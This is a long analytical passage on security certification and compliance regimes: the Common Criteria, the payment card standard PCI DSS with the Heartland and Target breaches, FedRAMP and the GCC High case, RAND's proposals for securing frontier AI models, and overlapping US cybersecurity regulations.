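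Defenders of certification accept that it is expensive and cannot rule out flaws, but say it improves products. In *The Common Criteria*, Jackson (2007) reports this view from a specialist named Smith. For Smith, the open question was whether vendors got enough for their money, because if evaluation costs too much they will stop doing it and nobody will benefit. The collaborative profiles also partly answer Anderson's criticism, since a vendor that has to use a shared profile has less say over what its product is tested against. Anderson replies that outside Europe vendors have gained control of these profiles too. He mentions certified fax machines that encrypt nothing and simply behave as a fax machine should.

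Anderson's criticism of the incentives is persuasive, but he supports it with examples and inside knowledge rather than a measured comparison of laboratories. He also concedes that certification had some limited success with smartcards, where a committee of European intelligence agencies kept evaluations honest for a while. The Orange Book did not have this conflict of interest, yet it produced few certified products and produced them late. Charging vendors at least meant that a government agency's staffing no longer limited how many products could be evaluated.

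### Certificates and later vulnerabilities

For a long time there was little data on whether certification worked. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a critic named Shapiro said the evidence so far suggested it was a waste of time and resources, and that he would be "extremely happy" to see evidence to the contrary. Lipner writes that by the late 1990s vulnerability researchers had shown that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the US certification scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and replaced them with narrow tests of specific features.

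Janovsky and colleagues then examined the whole Common Criteria archive. They collected records of 5,356 certificates and wrote software to match the certified products to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7 per cent. That figure is probably much too low, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but this share may be too high, since products often get an entry because someone has found a flaw in them.

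The researchers also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The assurance level's correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is effectively zero. Its correlation with average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The researchers also examined nine of the individual requirements that make up the levels. Six of them, including test coverage and vulnerability assessment, had correlations with severity of −0.24 to −0.35. The researchers call these correlations strong, but a correlation of −0.28 means that the assurance level accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the severity rankings (−0.28 squared is 0.08).

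This is some evidence for Smith's side, but much less than Shapiro asked for. The study compares only certified products, so it cannot show whether certification made any product safer. Products certified at higher levels may also be simpler or come from more careful companies. The comparison also leaves out smartcards, where certification has its best reputation, because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the database. The study found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities there, affecting 23 certificates.

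About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product was certified. The vendor may have fixed them by then, but the published documents often do not record this. The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates that followed the discovery of a vulnerability. In one, the vendor changed the manual so that customers would keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three were public before the product was certified. In several, a flaw was said to lie outside the part of the product that the laboratory had evaluated, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

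Certified products often contain other certified products, as when a smartcard uses a certified chip. This saves repeated evaluation but also spreads mistakes. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in the way Infineon's chips generated encryption keys that could let an attacker recover a private key. Estonia's national identity cards used one of the chips. A warning sent to EU governments in June named two other products and a company that had built on the chips, but not Infineon. Estonia did not learn until September that its cards were affected, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use them to vote online.

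Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16. *Chain of trust*, a later paper by Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), identified a dozen certified components on which at least a tenth of all certified products rely. If a single laboratory missed a flaw in one of these components, the flaw could therefore reach many products in many countries. But the public documents make such flaws easier to trace. The researchers who found a flaw in Google's Titan security key spent half a day to a day looking for similar certified products, while the sec-certs software found more in 15 minutes.

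### Baker's lessons for AI

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, reviewed this history in 2025 for a set of case studies that Microsoft commissioned on testing AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, he argues that setting security standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but has been "at best a partial success". He attributes the failures largely to politics and policy, and expects this history to help explain how AI safety standards will succeed and fail.

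Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) quotes him as saying that the early design of a testing scheme reflects the "DNA" of the moment that produced it. Experts in all eight fields that Microsoft studied agreed that such choices are hard to scale down or undo later. The Orange Book is a good example. It was designed for computers that held military secrets but also had users without security clearance, a problem most customers did not have, and the US government took three decades to give up broad evaluations of operating systems. Microsoft develops AI and would have to comply with any testing rules, so it has an interest in concluding that governments should be careful about strict ones, but Lipner's history independently supports the point.

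The Common Criteria may expand to cover AI. For its April 2026 workshop, the users' forum listed AI as a possible area for a new technical community, the kind of group that writes collaborative profiles. Such a profile would have to account for frequent model changes, because a Common Criteria certificate applies to a fixed configuration of a product and normally stays on the list for five years, while AI developers replace their models far more often.

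## The payment card standard: several programmes merged into one

The card companies merged their security rules without a treaty or government involvement, and they enforce the result by contract. In 1999 Visa announced a security programme for businesses that accept its cards, and it put the programme into force in 2001, according to the payment processor Worldpay. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon had their own programmes. A shop that took all four cards had to follow all four programmes, and many merchants found this confusing and struggled to comply.

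In December 2004 Visa and Mastercard aligned their programmes under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005), a blog post from the following April, lists the four programmes that companies had been managing at once and the twelve requirements that were to replace them. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), Visa wrote the first version, basing it on its own programmes. The merger was therefore more like rivals adopting one company's rules than equals negotiating, which may have made it easier. In September 2006 the four companies behind the original programmes and JCB, a Japanese card company, set up a body to maintain the standard, announced in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006).

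This is probably the closest any industry has come to fully harmonising its cybersecurity rules. However, each card company still has its own programme for validation and enforcement, as Cal State Fullerton's *Other Tools for Assessing Compliance with PCI DSS* explains. A merchant can use the same assessment for all of them, which must save audit costs, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

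### How the card companies enforce the standard

The twelve requirements cover areas such as firewalls, encryption, restricted access to card data and regular security testing. Version 3.2.1, which was in force until March 2024, divided them into 252 detailed requirements and had 417 test procedures.

Visa usually has contracts with banks rather than shops, and the bank that handles a shop's card payments has a contract with the shop. InfoSecCompliance (2008), a legal blog, describes this arrangement in an early breach at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. BJ's bank, Fifth Third, had agreed with Visa to follow Visa's security rules. Sovereign Bank, which had issued some of the affected cards, had no direct contract with either Fifth Third or BJ's. When a shop breaks the rules, the card company can fine the shop's bank, whose contract usually lets it recover the money from the shop.

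Merchants fall into levels according to how many card payments they handle. Vijayan (2015) reports that those with more than six million a year are in Level 1 and face the strictest demands. They generally need an assessor to inspect them each year, while most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. If a legitimate technical or business reason prevents a company from meeting a requirement, it may use a substitute, called a compensating control.

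Version 4.0 came out in March 2022 and took effect two years later. It brought in 13 new requirements then and another 51 on 31 March 2025, according to Verizon's *An industry guide to PCI security compliance*. The document grew from 139 pages to 360, mostly because of added guidance. Merchants now have to list, authorise and monitor the scripts, or small programs, that run on their websites' payment pages, because thieves tamper with these to copy card numbers as customers type them. Companies must also give more evidence that their controls keep working between assessments. They can now design their own controls if these achieve the same objectives, which makes the standard more flexible but somewhat less uniform.

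### Compliance between annual assessments

Verizon, a telephone company that also works as an assessor, has published compliance figures since 2010. The figures come from interim assessments, done some months before a company's annual one. Nearly all the companies had already passed an annual assessment, so the figures show how many kept their controls in place afterwards.

| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
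|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Earlier results were worse. The trade magazine Digital Transactions gives failure rates of 92.5, 88.9 and 80 per cent from Verizon's 2013, 2014 and 2015 reports, so between 7.5 and 20 per cent of companies met every requirement. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) says that when the standard first appeared, companies were expected to be able to sustain compliance within about five years.

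The two columns of the table look inconsistent because they measure different things. In the first column, a company with a single lapse counts as a failure. If each of the 252 detailed requirements were in place 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were in place on a given day would be 0.99²⁵², or about 8 per cent. More companies than that will meet every requirement, because real lapses tend to cluster in badly run companies, but the calculation shows how demanding the measure is.

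Changes from year to year may reflect who was in the sample more than how secure companies were. The share rose by more than 15 points in 2020, when companies in Asia and the Pacific went from 9 to 23 per cent of the data. About 85 per cent of those companies had everything in place, and Verizon's *The state of PCI DSS compliance* (2022) gives this as the likely reason for the rise. The samples have also shrunk. The published percentages are consistent with about 34 companies in 2022 and 63 in 2023, so the 14.3 per cent reported for 2023 represents nine companies. Verizon adds that many companies were busy moving to version 4.0 that year.

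It is still fairly clear that many companies pass an assessment and then let something lapse within months. The weakest area has consistently been regular security testing, which only 48 per cent of companies had fully in place in 2023.

### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for more than 250,000 US businesses. The code for one of its web forms, written around 2001, had a flaw that let outsiders send commands to the database behind it, a technique called SQL injection. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes how thieves used the flaw to enter the corporate network in late 2007. They took almost six months to reach the separate payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed through.

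Trustwave, then the largest firm of payment card assessors, validated Heartland as compliant on 30 April 2008, according to a Visa list quoted on the BreachExchange mailing list. The thieves must already have been inside the corporate network. *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) reproduces Heartland's account that they reached the payment system in May. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. Prosecutors estimated that it involved 130 million cards, and by the end of March 2010 it had cost Heartland $139.4 million, or $108.7 million after insurance, Digital Transactions reported. The total included $59.2 million to settle with Visa.

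Trustwave also certified the retailer Target, on 20 September 2013. Less than ten weeks later, thieves who had entered Target's network with a supplier's stolen login began copying card data from the tills in its US stores, and they continued until 18 December. Target's chief financial officer gave these dates to the US Senate in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2014). He said the breach affected about 40 million customers' card data and up to 70 million customers' personal details. *Target says credit card data breach cost it $162M in 2013-14* (Lunden, 2015) reports that the breach cost Target $252 million over those two years, or $162 million after insurance.

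Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to examine its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site that obtained the results, reported that once attackers were inside, nothing stopped them from taking control of every till in every store. Target is unlikely to have removed all its internal barriers in the ten weeks after Trustwave's visit, so Trustwave probably either missed the weakness or did not consider it non-compliant.

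### Whether any breached company was compliant

After the Heartland breach, a Visa executive told a security summit that nobody had yet found a company that was compliant when it was breached. The Council said the same. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) later reported that, of the nearly 300 card breaches Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2016, none was at a fully compliant company.

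If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, about 22 of the 300 companies should have been compliant by chance, even at 7.5 per cent, the lowest rate in Verizon's reports. But the finding that none were may overstate how much compliance helps, because many breached companies may never have passed an assessment, and investigators apply a harder test than assessors do. An assessor checks a sample of sites and devices, whereas an investigator knows where the thieves got in and can work back to the requirement that should have stopped them. With so many requirements, an investigator who looks hard enough will usually find a lapse. Verizon's interim assessments found at least one at 86 per cent of companies in 2023, even though no breach had prompted the search.

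The finding also affects whether a breached company is fined. A company that had been compliant is supposed to have a "safe harbor" from the card companies' fines, but The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reported that no company had yet received it after a post-breach audit. Visa removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies, and Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa may have done this to protect itself in court. Target told investors that it expected to be found non-compliant because breached companies nearly always are.

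The Council answers that validation covers one point in time. A company can stop complying as soon as it adds a server, and Verizon's figures show that lapses are common. One contributor to the BreachExchange list objected that the seal of approval would then lose its value almost as soon as a company received it.

The answer also fits Heartland badly. Heartland's assessors, Trustwave and its predecessors, had certified the company several times while the flaw in the web form was there, and the company said nothing significant had changed between its last certification and the intrusion. Either the flaw broke the standard and the certificates were wrong from the start, or a company could comply and still be open to the attack. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, leaned towards the second view. He complained of "glaring errors" in Trustwave's report, which had missed an entire data centre,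 but doubted that even a correct assessment would have prevented the breach.

Comparing breached and unbreached companies on individual controls would be a better test than asking whether each company met all of them. A rough comparison is possible for the requirement to log and monitor access to card data. According to eWeek's account of Verizon's 2018 report, only 8.4 per cent of breached companies met this requirement, whereas 60 per cent of the companies in the 2023 interim assessments did. The years and the examiners differ, and companies that keep good logs are probably more careful in general, but the gap is large enough to suggest that this control matters.

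### Chip cards

The industry also changed the card itself by adding a chip. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. The malware on Target's tills collected this stripe data. A chip contains a secret that it uses to approve each purchase but never sends to the till, so data stolen from a chip transaction is of little use for making a counterfeit card.

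Mulligan's answers to the Senate include two figures for the effect, both industry estimates. Losses from skimming (copying cards) fell by 72 per cent in Canada between 2008 and 2012, and losses on lost or stolen cards in Britain had fallen by 67 per cent since 2004. The Canadian figure is the better guide to counterfeiting, since the PIN, not the chip, stops a thief from using a stolen card in a shop. Neither figure has a comparison group, and Mulligan had a reason to choose favourable ones because Target was spending $100 million on chip technology. But falls of this size in actual losses are stronger evidence than any available for PCI DSS.

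Chips don't prevent fraud when a customer types a card number into a website. In Britain, fraud on phone and online purchases rose for several years after chip cards arrived, so the fall in shops overstates the total benefit. Mulligan conceded that online sales needed more protection. Criminals have since put a lot of effort into attacking payment pages. Verizon's 2024 report cites the security firm Recorded Future's count of 9,290 online shopping domains infected at some point in 2022. The count doesn't measure how much fraud moved from shops to websites, but it helps to explain why version 4.0 has rules about scripts.

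PCI DSS relies on millions of merchants to guard valuable data every day, while the chip makes the data less valuable to steal. Encryption can have a similar effect. After its breach, Heartland developed a system that encrypts card data on its way from the merchant. Heartland Payment Systems' *2010 Annual Report* cites an assessor's estimate that this could cut the share of a merchant's systems subject to PCI DSS by up to 79 per cent. Heartland was selling the system, but if the estimate is even roughly right, one technical change both protected the data and made the audit cheaper.

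### Who checks the assessors

The Council approves assessors, but each company chooses and pays the assessor that inspects it, as vendors choose and pay laboratories under the Common Criteria. By early 2010 there were about 100 approved firms with 1,500 assessors.

The *Star Tribune*'s *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) gives the most detailed account of how this worked in practice. Besides Target, the newspaper found at least six companies that had suffered breaches after Trustwave passed them. A former Trustwave assessor said he had completed about one assessment a week and often saw errors. He said someone on a salary of $100,000 could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 in bonuses by finishing as many reports as possible. Others in the industry said Trustwave sold cheap audits in the hope of selling more profitable security services later.

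Trustwave had performed thousands of assessments, though, and most were not followed by a known breach. A large assessor will have some breached clients even if its work is excellent. Outsiders could not tell whether Trustwave was worse than its competitors. They would have needed to know how many clients each firm had and how many of those suffered breaches, but Visa and Mastercard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret.

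An assessor that does poor work faces limited consequences. Most contracts cap its liability. The Council can put a firm on a public remediation list while it improves, but in 2014 it would not disclose complaints or past sanctions. Trustwave was not on the list at the time. More thorough work would also cost more. One analyst told the *Star Tribune* that a comprehensive audit of a company as complex as Target would take too much time and money.

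*Assurance and Sustainability* describes an arrangement with better incentives. US insurers set up a testing laboratory in 1894 because they worried about fires from electric light bulbs. The insurers paid for much of the fire damage, so they had reason to want strict tests, although the laboratory also came to depend on testing fees. A payment card assessor, by contrast, bears little of the loss when thieves steal a client's data.

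Carr made the more modest proposal that assessment firms share what they learned about new attack methods, without naming clients. The method that thieves used against Heartland had appeared in many earlier attacks, yet Heartland's assessors missed it. Carr thought competition between the firms was one of the obstacles to sharing.

*AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the Council has since tightened how it qualifies and oversees assessors. As an industry body, however, the Council has no statutory power over them. There seems to be no published measure of whether assessors now miss fewer problems. Verizon's 2024 report still describes the judgement of whether a control is in place as largely subjective and partly dependent on how far an assessor is willing to probe. Ivezic, a security consultant, points out that the firms that test AI models for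 their developers have even less oversight than payment card assessors.

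## FedRAMP: one security review for many US agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's main attempt at reciprocity in cybersecurity. It covers cloud services, such as email or data storage, that a provider runs on its own machines and rents out over the internet. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, began requiring agencies to use cloud services where feasible. Each agency did its own security review of a service, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal rules differently. A provider with ten agencies as customers could face ten reviews of one product.

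OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 to replace agencies' separate security reviews with a single review that all of them could use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme. Agencies already drew their controls from the same catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53, so FedRAMP had less to harmonise than the card companies did. The harder task was persuading agencies to rely on each other's work.

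### From security plan to reuse

Suppose a company wants to sell an online case management system to the Treasury. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual process. The company first works out whether a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm, which puts the system at the low, moderate or high impact level. Each level has its own baseline, or minimum set of controls. The company then writes a security plan and hires an approved assessor to test the controls and report any weaknesses. Finally, it sets a schedule for fixing them.

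The Treasury, as the company's sponsor, reviews these documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it does, an official signs an authority to operate. FedRAMP's office checks the package and lists the product on the public FedRAMP Marketplace website. The Department of Labor can then read the same package instead of commissioning new tests, but one of its own officials must still sign an authority to operate. Afterwards, the company scans its systems for vulnerabilities and the assessor returns periodically. FedRAMP can suspend or revoke the authorisation if the company fails to maintain security standards.

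For most of the programme's life, providers could also go through a board of chief information officers from GSA and the Defense and Homeland Security departments. The board accepted only the products it prioritised, so most other providers needed a sponsor.

### Reuse, cost and time

The 24 major federal agencies held 390 FedRAMP authorisations in June 2017 and 926 two years later, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security*. By April 2023 they held 1,478, covering about 300 services, an average of roughly five agencies per service. GSA counted more than 2,700 reuses by late 2021, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a reuse.

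GAO could not say whether FedRAMP had reduced costs, because OMB had never told agencies how to track them. Most of the agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring a product fell between $69,000 and $400,000. If each of the roughly 1,180 further authorisations in GAO's count had replaced a full review at those prices, agencies would have saved between $80 million and $470 million. The true figure is probably lower, because an agency that reuses a package still spends time reading it.

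Eight providers told GAO that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. These figures mix audit cost with the cost of the safeguards. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while another's $3 million also included staff and changes to its infrastructure.

The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) said it was "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year.

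In March 2025 GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Providers on this path no longer need an agency sponsor. They supply measurements against "Key Security Indicators" instead of long written descriptions of their controls, and software does much of the checking. FedRAMP also began calling its approvals "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with classes A to D, where A is a new entry level and D is the old high level.

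FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year and cleared its backlog. Few of these can have come from its new method, 20x, because the first 20x pilot had produced only 12 initial authorisations from 26 submissions. The second pilot, for moderate-impact services, received 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP approved the first of them in March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

The full version of 20x opened in June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to obtain a full Class C certification, roughly the old moderate level. Seven products had full Class A certifications. Another 12 had pilot certifications at Class B and about 14 at Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, and nearly 100 products had started the process. There seems to be no published figure for what a 20x certification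 costs a provider.

FedRAMP has also considered accepting assessments from outside government. Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* describes a proposed temporary route to the entry level. A provider could use an existing SOC 2 report (a common type of private audit) or the Defense Department's certification for contractors, if it handed over the full materials. This would extend reciprocity beyond other agencies' findings to those of private auditors working to a different standard.

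### Why agencies kept doing their own reviews

Agencies have often bypassed FedRAMP, although OMB requires them to use it. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use it, and nine were still using unauthorised services in the 2023 fiscal year. Some had specialised needs, or had bought the service before FedRAMP existed.

Even agencies that used FedRAMP did not fully trust each other's approvals. GAO's David Hinchman told Federal News Network that this part of the programme was not working as well as people would like, and that GAO had not really found the root cause. One likely cause is that the 2002 federal security law makes each agency responsible for its own information. If an official relies on another agency's review and a breach follows, that official still signed the authority to operate, so a second review offers some personal protection even if it finds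 nothing. A second review can also be justified on security grounds, because a system that is safe enough for training records may not be safe enough for the names of witnesses.

Sponsorship was another problem because the first agency to approve a product pays for the review, while later agencies get most of the benefit. Four providers told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor, and some agencies wanted to use a product but didn't want to do the work of sponsoring it.

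Congress tried to encourage reuse in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022. The Act requires an agency to presume that the security assessment in an existing FedRAMP package is adequate for its own authorisation. Agencies could previously repeat the work without giving a reason, but now an agency's head must find a "demonstrable need" before requiring more. The agency is still responsible for the security of the services it uses, so it still has its main motive for checking again.

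Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the law increased reuse. GAO last counted reuse only four months after the law passed. In July 2026 FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures on its public website. That November it said agencies were already widely using products from the 20x pilot, but Will reports that FedRAMP lacked the data to show this.

### Microsoft's GCC High and who takes the blame

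The approval of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data, shows what can go wrong when a product spreads across agencies before its security review is finished. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), written for the news organisation ProPublica, reconstructs the product's history from internal documents and interviews, many of them anonymous.

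The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessor examined it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but never received diagrams they considered adequate. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. By then other agencies and defence contractors were using the product, partly because they took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards.

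A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of GCC High in 2024. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High in December 2024, with conditions, because refusing would have disrupted the agencies that already relied on it.

Microsoft replies that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, that Microsoft supplied the information in other ways, and that its products meet federal requirements. John Bergin, Microsoft's representative in the talks, argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' findings because it approves the assessors, which is a fair description of reciprocity. But a FedRAMP reviewer said the team found a problem whenever it got to see inside the system, so full reciprocity would have removed a check that was still finding problems.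 According to a former reviewer, two assessors hired by Microsoft told FedRAMP in private that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Providers choose and pay their assessors, as they do under the Common Criteria and the payment card standard.

Each party had reason to want another to take responsibility for the approval. Without FedRAMP's authorisation, the Justice Department official who had approved the product would have had to answer for a serious hack. FedRAMP's interim director had concluded from a call with the White House that his office would take the political blame if hackers breached a service it had authorised. FedRAMP eventually authorised the product, but in an attached report it warned of unknown risks and told agencies to examine the package carefully. FedRAMP was supposed to spare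 agencies much of that work, which they often lack the staff to do.

GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. The law also leaves that decision to each agency, but agencies and contractors treated a Marketplace listing as a government seal of approval. Providers can face prosecution if they lie. The Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with misrepresenting a cloud platform's security, and she has pleaded not guilty. There is no public sign of such a case over GCC High.

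### Evidence on security

There is very little evidence that FedRAMP prevents breaches, though its requirements do change some products. Eight of the providers GAO questioned said that meeting the requirements took costly changes, and two had to alter how they encrypted data. GAO did not measure whether the changes made the services harder to attack.

Authorised services have also suffered serious failures. In 2023 Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorised, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems, although the department barred non-citizens from such work. Dudley and Burke report that Microsoft did not mention these engineers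 in the security plan it submitted for GCC High. Microsoft, which has since ended the practice, says it told officials about it before 2020.

In late 2025, FedRAMP's messages about an emergency directive from the government's cybersecurity agency "systematically failed to reach" many providers because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP (2026) now requires providers to receive and act on such messages, and sends test messages to check that they do. The requirement is modest, but years of assessments had evidently not ensured that providers could be reached in an emergency.

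None of this shows whether authorised services are safer than others. Finding out would require breach rates for similar services with and without authorisation, which nobody seems to have published.

### Using federal purchasing to secure AI

Governments can also use their purchasing power to impose rules on AI developers. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws lessons for AI from the Defense Department's contracts. The department at first let suppliers declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 auditors checked nine contractors and found that they had not met many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed outside assessments for most suppliers. After they objected to the burden, it cut the number needing an outside assessment from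 221,286 to 78,085.

The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a company about $37,000 a year, against $14,300 for assessing itself. At those prices, exempting some 143,000 suppliers from outside assessment saves them about $3.3 billion a year. Schoemaker therefore recommended sorting AI systems by risk and reserving audits for the riskier ones. He also wanted outside auditors to do much of the checking while the government kept the final decision. The GCC High case suggests this safeguard works only if the government is free in practice to refuse approval.

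The Defense Department issued its final rule in October 2024, and many contractors now need an outside assessment. But in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI plans that Schoemaker hoped to build on. Since August 2025, FedRAMP has instead given some AI services priority in its ordinary cloud process. Separately, several leading AI companies agreed with the White House in 2026 to hire outside auditors.

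The research organisation RAND has proposed something more specific. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They count seven regimes, although their list of cases has eight, including FedRAMP. They conclude that a regime needs four elements, and that a weakness in any of them leads to patchier compliance:

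- **Institutional capacity:** the authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. The office that enforces US health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose.
- **Requirements:** clear expectations, which someone has to keep up to date. The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade.
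- **Verification:** independent checks. Health regulators, like the Defense Department, found widespread failures once they stopped relying on self-assessment.
- **Enforcement:** penalties, public disclosure or the loss of a licence or contract. Regulators mostly use these as threats to get problems fixed.

One RAND proposal would add an AI office to FedRAMP. A developer that wanted federal agencies to use its models would be placed in a high, medium or low tier, write a security plan, pass an outside assessment and accept continued monitoring. The aim is to stop intruders from stealing or tampering with models, not to judge whether the models behave safely. The proposal would fill a gap, because agencies can already use leading models through approved cloud services even if the developer does not apply the same controls where it builds them. FedRAMP's review of those services does not cover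 the developer's training systems, where an attacker could alter a model.

Mitch and colleagues rate this option against three others:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting industry's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
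| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the researchers say there was too little public data on security performance to establish which kind of regime protects best. Authorisation for federal use scores in the middle largely because it is optional. A developer that found the rules too strict could give up federal sales, so the government might have to weaken the rules to keep developers participating.

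FedRAMP's history also suggests that the government loses leverage once its agencies depend on a product. An AI scheme could avoid this by barring agencies from using a model until its review was complete. But if that review were as slow as FedRAMP's used to be, models would be out of date by the time they were approved, a complaint critics also made about the Common Criteria.

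## Overlapping US federal cybersecurity rules and the effort to reduce them

FedRAMP lets federal agencies share a single security review when they buy cloud services, but they have no equivalent for regulating private companies. Each agency mostly writes and enforces its own rules. In July 2026, GAO reported 117 regulations with cybersecurity requirements, from 37 agencies, covering nine of the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure.

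Eighty of the 117 require companies to send information to the government without waiting for a request. Together they contain at least 125 reporting requirements: 48 for incidents such as breaches, 52 for security plans and other technical information, and 25 for reviews, audits or assessments.

### What GAO counted

GAO calls these requirements "potentially duplicative". It sorted the regulations by type of report, but did not check whether two agencies ask for the same facts or how many companies must report to both. The count therefore has the same limit as a crosswalk that only lists matches, because it shows that requirements are related without showing how they are related.

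In financial services, for example, GAO found 15 regulations from eight agencies that require companies to report incidents. No company is likely to face all 15, since credit unions and national banks, for instance, have different supervisors. In energy, GAO's sector count may understate the number of rules companies face. Only two of the sector's 19 regulations require incident reports, but Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by a security consultancy, points out that energy companies must also follow rules that GAO lists under other sectors, such as those for pipelines and nuclear plants.

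The total also depends on what counts as one regulation. GAO usually counted each part of the federal code once, but it listed the electricity industry's security standards individually. It searched the code for terms such as "cybersecurity", and many of the regulations it found are longer texts in which the relevant provision is a minor part. GAO acknowledges that another team might not get exactly the same results.

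An earlier count by the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of federal agencies, gives stronger evidence of duplication. In 2023 the council found 45 incident-reporting requirements at 22 agencies. *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations* (Healey and Dab, 2024) cites the council's further finding that the government used 13 separate forms and 10 websites for these reports. Only three of the 22 agencies recognised or accepted another agency's form, so a company that owed reports to several agencies would usually have had to describe the same incident several times.

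### Whether compliance crowds out security work

Companies complain more about the time the rules take from security work than about the number of rules. ONCD invited comments on the problem in August 2023 and published a summary in June 2024. It received 86 responses, totalling more than 2,000 pages, from 11 of the 16 sectors and from other groups. Many came from trade associations. ONCD reported that the lack of harmonisation and reciprocity harms security outcomes and raises costs, but noted that its summaries of the responses did not represent its own views.

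The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, the industry group that first published the financial sector's shared profile, said many of the sector's chief information security officers spend from 30 to more than 50 per cent of their time on regulatory compliance. In May 2025 GAO heard from two panels with 12 industry representatives in total. A few of them (two to four, by GAO's definition) said compliance took more than 50 per cent of their staff's time. Healey and Dab quote an estimate that some large firms may spend up to 40 per cent of their cybersecurity budget on compliance reports.

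These figures measure different things (a senior manager's time, a whole team's time and a budget). They are also testimony from regulated companies and their representatives, who would benefit from lighter rules. Not all the sources are independent of one another, because GAO chose participants for a later panel, in July 2026, from organisations that had already commented on ONCD's consultation or on a proposed reporting rule.

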